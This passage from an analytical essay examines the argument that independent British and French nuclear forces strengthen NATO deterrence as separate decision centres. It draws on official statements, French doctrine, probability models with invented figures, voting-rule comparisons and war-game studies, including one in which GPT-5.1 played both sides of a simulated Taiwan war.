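The ministry also concluded that Britain's force had to be "visibly capable of posing a massive threat on its own", without American permission or American attacks to distract Soviet defences. Short-range weapons would not be enough by themselves, because the Soviet Union could answer them with strategic weapons and Britain would have no reply. And if the force had only a modest chance of doing intolerable damage, Soviet leaders might see only a modest chance that Britain would use it.

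The ministry's reasoning about how much damage was enough works only for an attack on Britain alone. It argued that Britain needed less power than the United States because conquering Britain would be a much smaller prize. But a second centre is supposed to deter aggression against the alliance when the United States does not act, and the prize might then be most of Western Europe. The threatened damage would have to outweigh that larger gain.

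The ministry may have encouraged the later confusion about Ottawa. Right after making its case for a second centre, it said that the allies recognised the importance of the British contribution, citing the 1974 declaration as an example. CVCE, a research centre on European integration, presents the declaration as an answer to British and French concern about leaving the decision to Washington alone. Theatrum Belli goes further and finds in paragraph 6 the argument that several decision-makers complicate an aggressor's calculations. British ministers may well have hoped that people would read it that way, but NATO did not explicitly adopt that reasoning until its Warsaw summit in 2016.

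| Date | Source of the statement | What it credits the forces with | Uncertainty argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | British Ministry of Defence memorandum | A separate centre of decision that the Soviets must take into account | Yes, briefly |
| June 1974 | NATO, Ottawa | A deterrent role of their own that strengthens the alliance's deterrence | No |
| January 1980 | Pym in Parliament | A higher and less calculable risk for Moscow | Yes |
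| July 1980 | British Document 80/23 | A defence harder to predict and more dangerous to attack | Yes, most fully |
| 2010 | NATO, Strategic Concept | A deterrent role of their own that contributes to the allies' security | No |
| 2016 | NATO, Warsaw | Separate centres that complicate an adversary's calculations | Yes |

### Four claims about what a second centre does

Hoell divides the case for second centres into four claims and states what researchers should observe if each is true.

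The complication claim is the uncertainty argument in the strict sense. If it is true, the adversary's war plans, exercises and forces should provide separately for British or French nuclear use. The claim fails if the adversary regards the second force as an extension of the American one. Davis thinks it inconceivable that Britain would use Trident against American opposition, and a Russian planner might agree. But the claim requires only that Moscow think Britain might act while Washington was undecided, not that Britain would defy an American veto.

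The survivability claim is that forces spread across several countries are harder to destroy in one attack. With each extra centre, an adversary planning a first strike should need more warheads and more intelligence, and should think complete success less likely. But much of this benefit comes from the number and location of the weapons, and the United States could get some of it by hiding more submarines of its own. A separate government adds protection against the loss of command, because the British prime minister could still retaliate after an attack that killed the American leadership. Hoell's warning about perception also applies here, because an adversary that thinks London will never fire alone has less reason to use warheads on British submarines.

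Another argument for a second centre is that an ally close to the enemy may want to strike targets that matter less to the United States. Britain's bombers once had plans to attack the 40 Soviet air bases from which aircraft could reach Britain quickest. If this argument is right, second centres should keep target lists that differ from the American one and be willing to use them. Britain did keep a national list alongside NATO's, which is reasonable evidence for the first part. Willingness is harder to establish, because a British strike on targets that Washington wanted to leave alone could split the alliance in the middle of a war. McNamara wanted to prevent such independent strikes above all, so the argument, if true, supports his case as much as Britain's.

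According to the hedging claim, a national nuclear force insures a country against abandonment by the United States. This should make allies less anxious and so reduce the pressure on the United States to keep proving its commitment with costly or risky gestures. But Britain and France designed their forces on the assumption that the American arsenal would be there too, and without it they might lack the number or variety of weapons to cope alone. British nuclear weapons may also reassure the British government without reassuring Estonia, and the Baltic officials interviewed in 2018 were not reassured.

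Of the four benefits, only complication and hedging depend entirely on another government having the power to decide. More American weapons, or a greater British say in American target plans, could provide part of the other two.

### The French version

France built its nuclear force more for independence than to help NATO. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *French nuclear deterrence and Europe* lists as reasons the experience of two world wars, France's exposure to nuclear blackmail in the 1956 Suez crisis, and deep doubts about the American commitment. Those doubts grew after 1957, when the Soviet Union acquired missiles that could reach American cities. De Gaulle thought the superpowers might confine a war to Europe to spare their own territory.

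French officers turned this into a theory of how a weak state could deter a strong one. CVCE names the generals Pierre Gallois, André Beaufre and Lucien Poirier as its main authors. Gallois argued for what became known as proportional deterrence, which rests on the point about a smaller prize that the British ministry also made in 1980. In the terms used earlier, when G is smaller, a smaller C is enough to deter, as long as q is high. France could therefore deter an attack on itself with a modest force, provided the weapons survived and Moscow was sure that France would use them.

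Gallois thought q would be high only for an attack on France. He believed that no government would accept its own destruction for another country, and that nuclear weapons had made military alliances unreliable. This is a strong argument for a French bomb but a poor one for a second centre that protects the allies. If an American president will not risk New York for Hamburg, it is not obvious why a French president would risk Paris for it. One possible answer is Britain's claim that being closer makes it more willing to fight for Europe, but a small country close to the front is also less likely to survive retaliation.

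Beaufre was much closer to the British position. He thought that independent allied forces could make deterrence more stable, because an adversary would have to allow for several governments with different interests. In his view, a small force got most of its deterrent effect from existing alongside a large one, so he wanted the allies to coordinate their strategies without merging their decisions. Kissinger made a similar argument in 1963, and both arguments have the problem that closer coordination makes the allies' decisions more correlated.

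De Gaulle also thought that the French force could trigger American intervention if Washington hesitated. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose Moscow expects the United States to stay out, puts the chance of a French strike at 10 per cent, and would suffer 20 units of damage from it. The French threat then adds 2 units to Moscow's expected losses. If Moscow instead sees an even chance that a French strike would draw in the United States, which would do another 100 units of damage, the expected loss rises to 10 per cent of 70 (20 plus half of 100), or 7 units. Most of the deterrent effect would then come from American weapons that France does not control, which is why the same idea alarmed McNamara.

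### Does a second centre advertise doubt?

The objection that most embarrassed British officials was that nobody who trusted the American guarantee would need a second centre as insurance. According to Davis, the argument for a second centre both casts doubt on the American promise and hints at disloyalty in an alliance whose members are supposed to consult one another and follow joint plans. The argument also brought Britain uncomfortably close to de Gaulle's position. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy quoted by Davis, wrote in 1980 that officials had responded with "an embarrassed and resolute silence".

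Document 80/23 broke that silence by distinguishing Britain's trust in the United States from Soviet perceptions of it. The Ministry of Defence maintained that Britain believed the Americans, but that deterring an adversary depends on "what that adversary may believe", and Soviet leaders with very different values might misjudge the United States. This logic is sound, because Britain could trust the United States completely and still expect Soviet leaders to doubt it.

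But the same standard applies to Britain's own force. If American declarations and more than 300,000 American troops, roughly the number in Europe at the time, could fail to convince Moscow, British declarations might fail too. Publishing the argument also had a drawback, since Soviet leaders could read in an official British document that the American guarantee might not convince them. The drawback was probably small, because Europeans had been discussing the problem openly for twenty years.

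McNamara's worry about encouraging other states is harder to answer, because the British argument from nearness applied even better to West Germany. The ministry wrote that no other European ally was "even remotely a potential candidate" to provide an independent nuclear force. That fairly described politics in 1980, but it doesn't explain why two extra centres should strengthen deterrence and a third should not.

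American officials eventually made the British argument too. Franklin Miller, who had worked on nuclear policy in the White House, said in a 2010 speech in London that both governments had believed during the Cold War that two decision centres complicated Soviet decisions. He added that nobody could be completely confident that an aggressive Russian leadership would expect the United States to protect a Britain without nuclear weapons. Miller's example was an attack on Britain itself, where retaliation is most credible, so it gives less support to the claim that British weapons protect Poland or Estonia.

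### The wording since 2010

NATO kept close to the Ottawa formula for decades. In its 2010 Strategic Concept, the main statement of its policy, the allies called the alliance's strategic forces, "particularly those of the United States", the supreme guarantee of their security. They now said that the British and French forces had a deterrent role, rather than just the capability to play one, but still did not explain how it worked. As late as 2014, the Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, left the future importance of a second centre as "a matter for discussion".

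NATO gave the explanation at its Warsaw summit in July 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea. The allies' communiqué recognised that Britain and France had separate centres of decision-making, and that these helped deterrence "by complicating the calculations of potential adversaries". NATO repeated the idea in its 2022 Strategic Concept. Every ally, including the United States, now officially agreed with what British ministers had argued since the 1960s.

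Britain's declared policy puts more weight on deliberate vagueness about when it would use nuclear weapons. In evidence published in 2014, the Ministry of Defence told Parliament that Britain would use them only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies, and that it would not be more precise "in order not to simplify the calculations of a potential aggressor". Later governments have kept that position. An adversary is therefore unsure when Britain would act, as well as which of the three governments might act first. Neither Britain nor NATO has explained why a more complicated calculation should make an adversary hold back in a crisis rather than strike first.

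## What formal models show

McNamara and the British ministers argued about quantities that none of them stated, such as the chance that London would retaliate when Washington did not. Anyone who builds a formal model has to state these quantities, and can then calculate how large an effect must be to matter. The worked examples below use invented figures.

### The chance that somebody responds

Suppose an alliance has n decision centres, and an adversary thinks that centre i would answer an attack with nuclear weapons with probability pᵢ. That centre holds back with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the governments decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is the product of these terms. Somebody responds in every other case, so the chance of at least one response is

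1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If the United States would respond with probability 0.30 and Britain and France with probability 0.15 each, and they decide independently, the chance that all three hold back is 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.51. The chance of at least one response is therefore about 0.49, compared with 0.30 for the United States alone. The two allies raise the chance of a response by almost two-thirds, although neither is likely to act.

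Much of this gain disappears if the governments react to one another. If Britain and France act only when the United States does, the chance of a response stays at 0.30. A president who wants to avoid a nuclear war over Estonia may also find it easier to hold back if two other governments can retaliate. If the American figure then falls to 0.10, the chance of at least one response is about 0.35, only slightly higher than with the United States alone.

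Even that small improvement may not strengthen deterrence, because an adversary also cares who responds. Suppose an American response would cause Moscow 100 units of damage and a British or French one 20. The United States alone, with a 0.30 probability of responding, threatens an expected loss of 30 units. Three independent centres threaten about 36. If Washington relaxes and its probability drops to 0.10, the expected loss from all three falls to 16. Moscow then faces a slightly higher chance of some response than it would from the United States alone, but only about half the expected damage.

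Whether this matters depends on how Russia's leaders regard a small nuclear strike on their country. If they would find losing Moscow and a few other cities as intolerable as losing the whole country, deterrence depends on the chance of any response, and the extra centres still help. If they would accept the smaller loss for a large enough gain, an alliance that trades American commitment for British and French weapons loses more deterrence than it gains.

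### When decisions go together

British and French decisions would probably not be independent of American ones. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) assumes independence to keep the mathematics manageable, but calls it highly unlikely in practice because allies share intelligence, hold discussions and influence one another. They might also receive the same warning and fear the same threat.

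When the two countries' decisions are correlated, Britain raises the overall chance of a response by the chance that the United States holds back, multiplied by the chance that Britain responds *given that the United States has held back*. If the decisions were independent, Britain would add 0.70 × 0.15, or about 10 percentage points, using the figures above. If American restraint would usually persuade Britain to hold back too, the second figure might be 0.03, and Britain would add only about 2 points.

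American and British decisions can also be negatively correlated. If Washington hesitates, as in the case Hoell describes, London might be more likely to act because nobody else would be left to do so. If the chance of a British response after American restraint were 0.25, Britain would add more than 17 percentage points to the overall chance of a nuclear response. Moscow therefore learns little from estimates of Britain's general willingness to use nuclear weapons, because it has to judge what Britain would do after its main ally had decided against using them.

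Independence also allows a government to stay out. In the example with three independent centres, the chance that all three respond is less than 1 per cent. When there is a response, it comes from one government alone four times out of five, and the United States is not involved about two times in five.

An adversary can try to weaken deterrence by giving some decision centres a reason not to respond. Russia could attack Poland, leave British and French territory alone, and promise both governments to keep doing so if they stay out of the war. If such assurances lowered the British and French probabilities of responding from 0.15 to 0.02 each, the chance of at least one response would drop from 0.49 to 0.33. The "supreme national interests" exception that Britain won at Nassau similarly lets the British government withhold its submarines from NATO as well as fire their missiles without American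 consent.

### Leaving something to chance

All these calculations take each government's probability as given, but it is hard to explain why a government would start a nuclear exchange that might destroy its own country. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that a state can still make a threat credible by creating a risk of war it does not fully control. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom. Nobody on the slope knows exactly how likely they are to slip, and a state that steps onto it may fall and drag its adversary down too, even if both would rather stop.

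Schelling thought that merely trying to "keep the enemy guessing" about a response could fail. If a government remains entirely free to choose, the adversary may guess that the government will prefer not to strike back, especially if the aggression comes in moderate steps. The threat is more believable if the government is so involved, for example by placing troops in the way, that it is not sure it could avoid a fight.

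Britain's deliberate vagueness about nuclear use is open to this criticism. If Moscow believes that every allied government would rather hold back after an attack on Estonia, adding another decision centre does little to deter it. If three centres each have an independent 1 per cent chance of responding, the chance that at least one responds is only about 3 per cent. A second centre helps if its government's preferences differ from Washington's, perhaps because it is closer to the fighting. But British troops in Estonia may do as much for credibility as British warheads, because they make it harder for London to stand aside.

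A second centre could also deter because nobody fully controls how governments decide in a crisis. Schelling pointed out that officials act on incomplete evidence and ambiguous warnings, that a decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, and that someone with delegated authority may not decide as the president or cabinet would have. Each additional government adds another such process that Moscow can neither predict nor control. This is a difficulty for supporters of second centres, because the deterrence comes from the same possibility of error and loss of control that makes the weapons dangerous in peacetime. An ally that made its command system perfectly safe would lose some of this deterrent effect.

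### Accidents and the break-even condition

The same formula applies to mistakes, and a risk that looks negligible in one year builds up over time. Suppose each centre has a 0.001 chance per year of an unwanted launch. Over forty years, the chance of at least one such launch is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4 per cent, with one centre. With three centres, the exponent is 120 (3 × 40), and the chance rises to 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11 per cent.

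Each additional centre also adds less to deterrence than the one before, but almost as much to the accident risk. In the earlier example, Britain adds 10.5 percentage points to the chance of a response, France then adds 8.9, and a fourth centre with the same probability would add 7.6. The gains shrink because a new centre raises the chance of a response only in cases where all the others hold back, and those cases become rarer as centres are added. When governments share a false warning, their mistakes may coincide. At least one unwanted launch is then less likely than if they erred independently, but several countries may launch at once.

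These two effects give a break-even condition. Let d be the yearly chance of a deliberate attack with the existing centres, d′ the chance once another centre has joined, and a the accident risk that the new centre brings. If a deliberate attack and an unwanted launch are equally bad, the new centre helps only if

d − d′ > a

If a new centre adds a 0.001 yearly chance of an unwanted launch, it has to cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by at least 0.001 to offset that risk. If the chance of attack is 0.01, the centre has to cut it by only a tenth. If the chance is 0.0005, even making attack impossible would not be enough. The same force can therefore make an alliance safer if the adversary is seriously tempted to attack, but less safe otherwise. An unwanted launch at a single city might do less harm than a general war, and if it did half as much, the required reduction would halve.

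The higher chance of retaliation does not by itself show how much an extra centre reduces d. Raising that chance from 0.30 to 0.49 changes Moscow's decision only when the prize is worth between 30 and 49 per cent of the loss that retaliation would bring. Either way, Moscow would hold back if the prize were smaller and attack if it were larger. Suppose a tempting opportunity arises once in twenty years, and one in five falls within that range. The two allies then reduce the yearly chance of attack by 0.01, five times the accident risk of 0.002 that they add. If an opportunity arises once a century and one in twenty falls within the range, the reduction is only 0.0005, which is less than the added accident risk, so the allies do more harm than good.

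The condition is stricter if the aim is to prevent nuclear war rather than every kind of attack. Three centres raise the chance of a nuclear response to any attack from 0.30 to 0.49, so when deterrence fails, the war is more likely to become nuclear. Attacks would have to become about two-fifths less frequent to keep the yearly chance of deliberate nuclear war the same. NATO governments also want to prevent conventional invasion, so they may think a somewhat higher nuclear risk is worth accepting, but the British documents of 1980 did not describe the choice that way.

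In *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996), the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator reached a similar conclusion about the spread of nuclear weapons in general. They argued that qualitative claims cannot settle whether more nuclear powers would make deliberate nuclear war more or less likely. A model has to predict how much each nation's probability of starting such a war will change. Pym's statement that a second centre made the Soviet risk "inescapably higher" and McNamara's warning about danger both gave the direction of an effect but not its size.

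### When the power to act alone invites attack

The break-even condition leaves out pre-emption. McNamara said that a small force invites attack if the enemy thinks it may act alone. The uncertainty argument depends on the enemy thinking this, because a force that Moscow expects never to act alone adds nothing to its calculations. In peacetime, Moscow can believe that Britain might fire if attacked but not otherwise. This is harder to believe once fighting has begun, because London may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming and that it must fire its weapons before they are destroyed.

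The survivability of Britain's forces largely determines whether that belief makes Moscow more careful or more likely to strike. Let s be Moscow's estimate of the chance that Britain is about to launch, L the damage a full British strike would do, and M the damage Britain could still do after a Soviet first strike. If Moscow waits, it expects damage of s × L. If it strikes first, it expects damage of M, on the cautious assumption that Britain would retaliate with everything left. Moscow therefore does better by striking first when s is greater than M ÷ L, the share of Britain's destructive power that would survive.

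| British force | Damage if Moscow waits and Britain strikes (L) | Damage after a Soviet first strike (M) | Moscow gains by striking first if it puts the chance of a British strike above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers on known airfields | 20 | 2 | 10 per cent |
| Submarines, most of them hidden | 20 | 18 | 90 per cent |

The table assumes that the United States stays out. If an attack on British airfields also carried a 30 per cent chance of an American response that inflicted a loss of 100 units, Moscow's expected loss from striking first would be 32 units even against bombers. It could lose only 20 by waiting, so it would never do better by striking first. McNamara's warning therefore applies best to a vulnerable force whose owner the United States seems ready to abandon, which is also when an ally would most want a force of its own.

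Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. His example was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Each would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling first tried a formula like the one for retaliation. It combined the chance that the other side really wants to attack, the chance that it thinks I want to, the chance that it thinks I think it wants to, and so on. He gave this up because he had to guess each term separately, with no way to derive the series from the situation.

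His replacement model gave each player a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, a mistake or preferences that the other side had misread. In one example, each player scores 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both do, while a successful surprise attacker scores 0.5 and its victim −0.5. Fear raises the chance of war abruptly in this game, because both players hold back until the chance that the other will attack anyway passes a threshold, and then both attack. With these scores the threshold is 50 per cent.

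The game has two players, but adding opponents could change the outcome. If Moscow faces one opponent with a 25 per cent chance of attacking out of turn, that chance is well below the threshold and Moscow holds back. If it faces three independent opponents, each with the same chance, the probability that at least one attacks is 58 per cent, and Moscow strikes first. This extension assumes that a surprise attack would work as well against three opponents as against one, which depends on how survivable their forces are.

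An attacker with an independent one-in-two chance of destroying each of three nuclear forces has only a one-in-eight chance of destroying all three. But the British and French forces' chances of survival are correlated, because an advance in finding submarines could expose both at once.

The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter insisted that survival was much harder to guarantee than most people thought. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he called the requirements for deterrence "stringent" and rejected the belief, which he attributed to General Gallois among others, that two sides deter each other simply by having weapons and the means to deliver them. According to a Hudson Institute account of his work, Herman Kahn also warned against testing a force only against what Wohlstetter called "U.S.-preferred attacks", those that suit the defender. A British planner would make that mistake by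 assuming that war would always come with plenty of warning and several submarines already at sea.

### Catalytic war and de Gaulle's trigger

Kahn had feared catalytic war, in which a third country provokes a war between the superpowers. De Gaulle's trigger idea used that danger as a deterrent. *A Strategy of Diffusion*, an article in the American magazine *The New Leader*, explained that France needed a force just large enough to threaten to set off an all-out nuclear war, not an invulnerable one able to deter a superpower on its own.

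If Washington relaxed its own commitment, the trigger could restore some of the lost deterrence. In the example where the American probability falls to 0.10, Moscow's expected loss falls from 30 units to 16. If there is also an even chance that any British or French strike would bring in the United States, the total chance of American involvement rises to about 0.22 and Moscow's expected loss to about 28. The alliance regains most of the deterrence it lost, but only because Washington has less control over whether it fights.

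However, the trigger increases what Moscow stands to lose by waiting as well as by attacking. In the bomber example, pre-emption was never worthwhile when an attack on Britain carried a 30 per cent chance of an American response. But if a British first strike would have an even chance of bringing in the United States, Moscow stands to lose 70 units, not 20, if it waits and Britain launches. It still stands to lose 32 by striking first, so attacking becomes the better choice once it puts the chance of a British launch above 46 per cent. De Gaulle's trigger can thus make pre-emption attractive when it otherwise would not be, though only in a very bad crisis.

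An accidental launch would have the same even chance of bringing in the United States, so an ally that threatens to trigger a superpower war also risks triggering one by mistake.

Wohlstetter doubted that small nuclear forces could deter. His 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs* examined what he called the "N+1" problem, the addition of one more country to the existing nuclear states, and focused mainly on Europe. *Rethinking N+1*, in The National Interest, summarises his view that NATO members that might otherwise build weapons should rely on the American nuclear umbrella. New nuclear states tended to see the next country as the problem, but Wohlstetter thought their own programmes were a problem because they could damage the alliance's cohesion and defences (Henry Sokolski's commentary in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009).

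By 1968 Wohlstetter was arguing that the Soviet Union could neutralise the whole French force with a small percentage of its own strategic forces. The technical defects of small forces, he wrote, also limited their potential for "triggering one major power against the other". If French aircraft could not reach their targets, they would do little damage and give Moscow little reason to retaliate against anyone else. He added that even a force that worked perfectly as a trigger would protect only its owner. Non-nuclear countries would remain open to coercion, and he doubted that giving every country bombs was the way to protect them.

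His technical objection depends on the state of the French force at the time. A deeper weakness is that Washington and Moscow would both have strong reasons to stop the trigger from working. Moscow could retaliate only against France and say so publicly, and Washington could announce that it had taken no part. De Gaulle needed one of them to be unable or unwilling to limit the war. That is most likely if the superpowers' forces are vulnerable, so that neither can risk waiting to find out who fired. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* recommends a force that can survive an attack, because a government with such a force can cope better with false alarms and attacks inspired by mischief. As both superpowers put more missiles in submarines and hardened silos, they became less exposed to catalytic war, and the French trigger probably became less convincing.

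### Do more nuclear states mean more danger?

Other modellers have asked how the risk of nuclear war changes as more states acquire nuclear weapons. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assumed that a conflict between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state may become nuclear, but that fear of retaliation makes this unlikely when both states have nuclear weapons. They concluded that as weapons spread, the chance of a conflict between two states becoming nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state is armed.

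The rise and fall come from the number of pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons, because in this model asymmetry is more dangerous than the weapons themselves. If n of N states have nuclear weapons, there are n × (N − n) such pairs. With ten states, one nuclear power makes nine such pairs, five make 25, and ten make none.

The result for a world where every state is armed depends on treating the risk between two nuclear states as zero. Suppose instead that each nuclear pair carries a small risk e, and each pair with only one nuclear state a risk m. If all ten states in a system are armed, there are 45 nuclear pairs and the total risk is about 45e, compared with 9m if only one is armed. Arming all ten is then safer than arming one only if e is less than a fifth of m. The chance of an accident or a vulnerable force could easily push e above that.

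Taken literally, the model counts against the first few additional decision centres, because they create more mixed pairs, in which only one state has nuclear weapons, than they remove. In a world of ten states, a third nuclear state raises the number of mixed pairs from 16 to 21. But most of the new pairs would be harmless in Britain's case, since nobody expected a war between Britain and, for example, Denmark. The pair that mattered for deterring Moscow was Britain and the Soviet Union, and British weapons meant that both states in it were nuclear-armed. The model also treats conflicts as fights between two states, so it cannot show whether British weapons protect Norway, or whether the United States relaxes its own efforts because Britain is armed.

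Berkowitz (1985), in *Proliferation, Deterrence, and the Likelihood of Nuclear War*, argued that the optimistic and pessimistic views of proliferation are both logical and probably both true some of the time. Which one holds depends on how well nuclear powers can deter one another, represented by the size of e in the pair-counting example. Berkowitz thought the conditions for stable deterrence varied systematically, so governments could work out when a new nuclear state would be a threat and when it would be an asset. For the British and French forces, the answer again depends on their survivability and on whether Moscow believed that London and Paris would use them.

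Intriligator and Brito took up the same question in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981), and concluded in 1996 that any answer needed numerical estimates. In related work, they argued that some arms races lead to peace and some disarming races to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, traced these results to questionable assumptions about when a state would launch or refrain from a nuclear attack, and about the nature of nuclear war. Models of second decision centres are open to the same objection, since nobody has observed whether a 15 per cent chance of British retaliation would make a Soviet or Russian leader give up a prize.

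Models with many states and alliances are less reassuring about nuclear weapons in general. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) lets states choose their allies, whatever their strength and whatever advantage attackers or defenders have. In the cases the paper treats as most relevant, no set of alliances based only on military strength and nuclear capability is stable. It concludes that trade, or something like it, is needed to explain why denser alliances last and why many non-nuclear countries live in relative peace. So even if NATO's long survival shows that deterrence has worked, that survival may owe much to ties unrelated to the number of decision centres.

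### Requiring more than one vote

McNamara wanted one authority to control all the weapons, while Britain and France wanted each owner to be able to fire its own. Aambø studies arrangements between these positions, using a model in which a coalition of four states owns its weapons jointly and votes on whether to retaliate. Each member has one probability of voting to retaliate after a real attack and another after a false alarm. If one vote is enough to launch, the formula for the chance of retaliation is the same as for independent centres.

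The table applies Aambø's equations to two of the study's cases. In the first, each member votes to retaliate after 85 per cent of real attacks and 5 per cent of false alarms. In the second, the members are less resolute and less accurate, and the figures are 60 and 20 per cent.

| Rule for launching | 85/5 case: real attack | 85/5 case: false alarm | 60/20 case: real attack | 60/20 case: false alarm |
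|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government decides alone | 85% | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| Any one of four | 99.9% | 18.5% | 97.4% | 59.0% |
| Any two of four | 98.8% | 1.4% | 82.1% | 18.1% |
| All four must agree | 52.2% | under 0.1% | 13.0% | 0.2% |

Letting any one member launch gives the strongest deterrent and by far the most mistakes. Requiring two votes gives a stronger deterrent and fewer mistakes than a single decision-maker. Aambø scored each rule across 14 sets of probabilities by subtracting the chance of mistaken retaliation from the chance of justified retaliation. With equal votes and the best threshold, which was usually two, the coalition averaged 0.81, compared with 0.57 for a single decision-maker.

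Some of that advantage comes from how Aambø set up the comparison. The single decision-maker is always the same member, even when that member has the worst information, whereas a real alliance would probably choose the member with the best information. The score also gives equal weight to failing to retaliate and retaliating by mistake. Excluding the one set of probabilities that is close to guesswork, the two-vote rule led to mistaken retaliation in about 12 per cent of false alarms. No government would accept that rate for nuclear weapons. If false alarms are much more common than attacks, a stricter rule might be better.

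NATO has three states that can each decide alone to use nuclear weapons. In terms of whether there will be any nuclear response, it is therefore much closer to the one-vote rule, which gives strong deterrence but a high risk of mistakes. Aambø instead describes NATO's present arrangement as essentially control by a single state.

Requiring two votes would reduce mistakes, but it would strengthen deterrence only if the members were more likely than not to retaliate. Doubts about extended deterrence arise because they may not be. If the probability of retaliation is 0.30 for the United States and 0.15 each for Britain and France, the chance that at least two would vote to retaliate is only about 10 per cent. That is a third of the chance that the United States alone would retaliate, and a fifth of the chance that at least one of three independent centres would. A two-vote rule would also prevent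 Britain or France from acting after the other two had refused, which is the situation for which both governments say they need their own force.

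## Simulations and statistical studies

Formal models need numbers that nobody has observed, such as how much an American president would relax if allies had nuclear weapons of their own. Some researchers look for evidence by putting players, and more recently a language model, into invented crises. Others compile records of real disputes and compare those that involved nuclear states with those that did not.

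### When nuclear weapons spread within blocs

*Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology* (Brody, 1963) came close to simulating the dispute over second centres. Brody used the Inter-Nation Simulation, a game that Harold Guetzkow and his colleagues had developed at Northwestern University. Small teams governed invented nations. Each team used its nation's resources to produce military strength or consumer goods, and had to satisfy "validators", which represented the domestic groups whose support a government needs.

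Brody ran the game seventeen times with high-school students. At the start, only the leading nation in each of two opposing blocs had nuclear weapons, and midway through each run other members acquired them too. After the weapons spread, players felt less threatened by the opposing bloc and more threatened from inside their own. The blocs became less cohesive, and the two-camp division of the world began to break down.

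The lower threat from outside in Brody's simulation supports the case for second centres, since an ally with its own weapons has less reason to fear abandonment. McNamara could have cited the other results against them. If armed allies drift apart, Washington may become less willing to fight for them, and in the models such a drop in willingness cut Moscow's expected loss by about half. But Brody armed both blocs at once, so his players may have felt safer because of their own new weapons or because the other bloc was falling apart too. In Europe, by contrast, the two extra centres were both in NATO.

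Blocs may also have broken up too easily in the game. *Inter-Nation Simulation and Contemporary Theories of International Relations* (Coplin, 1966) described a later run in November 1964 in which a nation modelled on an Eastern European state suddenly joined the American-style bloc because the move was profitable. In a real government, vested interests and habit would have discouraged such a switch. NATO's members also had troops and bases on one another's territory, which made leaving much harder than it was for the students playing the game.

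Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, argued that researchers must judge a simulation by the purpose they use it for. Brody's game is useful for suggesting that an ally's weapons can change relations inside an alliance, but it is a poor guide to the size of that change. The historical cases are mixed. France left NATO's military command in 1966, six years after its first nuclear test, while Britain stayed and tied its force more closely to American plans. China and the Soviet Union, once close allies, fought on their border in 1969, five years after China's first test. However, France and China already distrusted their larger allies before they had the bomb, and that distrust was one reason they built it.

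### How players behave in war games

War games with officials and experts address the more basic question of whether people who can launch nuclear weapons are willing to do so. Senior American officials took part in many such games during the Cold War. According to *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, an *International Security* article based on declassified records, players decided against launching partly because they feared retaliation and partly because they worried about their reputations. If British and French leaders feel the same reluctance, each extra centre adds only a little to the chance of a response. Schelling's objection to keeping the enemy guessing rested on the same point.

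The design of a game can reverse its result, though. In the early 1950s, a group of mathematicians and a group of social scientists at RAND each built political-military games to study nuclear weapons. The mathematicians were quick to launch, while the social scientists held back. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) attributes the difference mainly to the greater realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions.

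In a more recent game, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 580 players faced crises in which cyber weapons might disable nuclear forces. Uncertainty and fear about their own side's weaknesses gave them no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because players who trusted their cyber weapons had more reason to attack the enemy's forces. The finding on uncertainty mildly supports the uncertainty argument, since McNamara's warning about pre-emption holds only if an unsure adversary attacks. But these players were unsure whether weapons would work, whereas a Soviet leader facing NATO would have been unsure which government might fire, and might have reacted differently.

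In *Nuclear Games*, a study by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, players in a world with more nuclear-armed states became less inclined to threaten one another as missile defences spread. However, widespread defences would also make it harder for a small British or French force to reach its targets, which would weaken Britain and France as second decision centres.

Some researchers have replaced human players with computer models. Bremer (1970), in *National and International Systems*, turned the Inter-Nation Simulation into a computer model. Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They gave it a theory of escalation, along with material from a Heritage Foundation exercise held in October 2025, in which 15 academics, officers, congressional staff and other experts played out a war between the United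 States and China over Taiwan. The model then played both sides 100 times in each of four versions of the war. The United States was the only nuclear government on the allied side.

In the baseline version, China won 32 per cent of the runs and was first to use nuclear weapons in about 15 per cent. Those figures fell to 19 and about 10 per cent in a version where the United States had a larger arsenal of non-strategic nuclear weapons, including bombs on aircraft based in the region, along with ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. An alliance may therefore be able to gain some deterrence by adding weapons under the same president, without adding a second government that can fire them.

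In a third version, China made a limited nuclear strike on the American territory of Guam when the war and its domestic politics were going badly. Keay and Peters found that the United States could win by avoiding immediate nuclear retaliation and continuing to destroy Chinese forces with conventional weapons. This would be harder with several decision centres because, with the probabilities used earlier for three independent centres, all three governments would hold back only about half the time. McNamara wanted central control for a similar reason, although he was trying to save cities rather than preserve an advantage in a conventional war.

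The percentages deserve little weight. With 100 runs of each version, a difference between 15 and 10 per cent could easily be due to chance. More runs would make the figures more precise but not more realistic, because one model, GPT-5.1, decided for both governments, guided by one theory. Its choices are evidence of how it applies that theory, which Chinese leaders may not share.

### Counting nuclear states in a crisis

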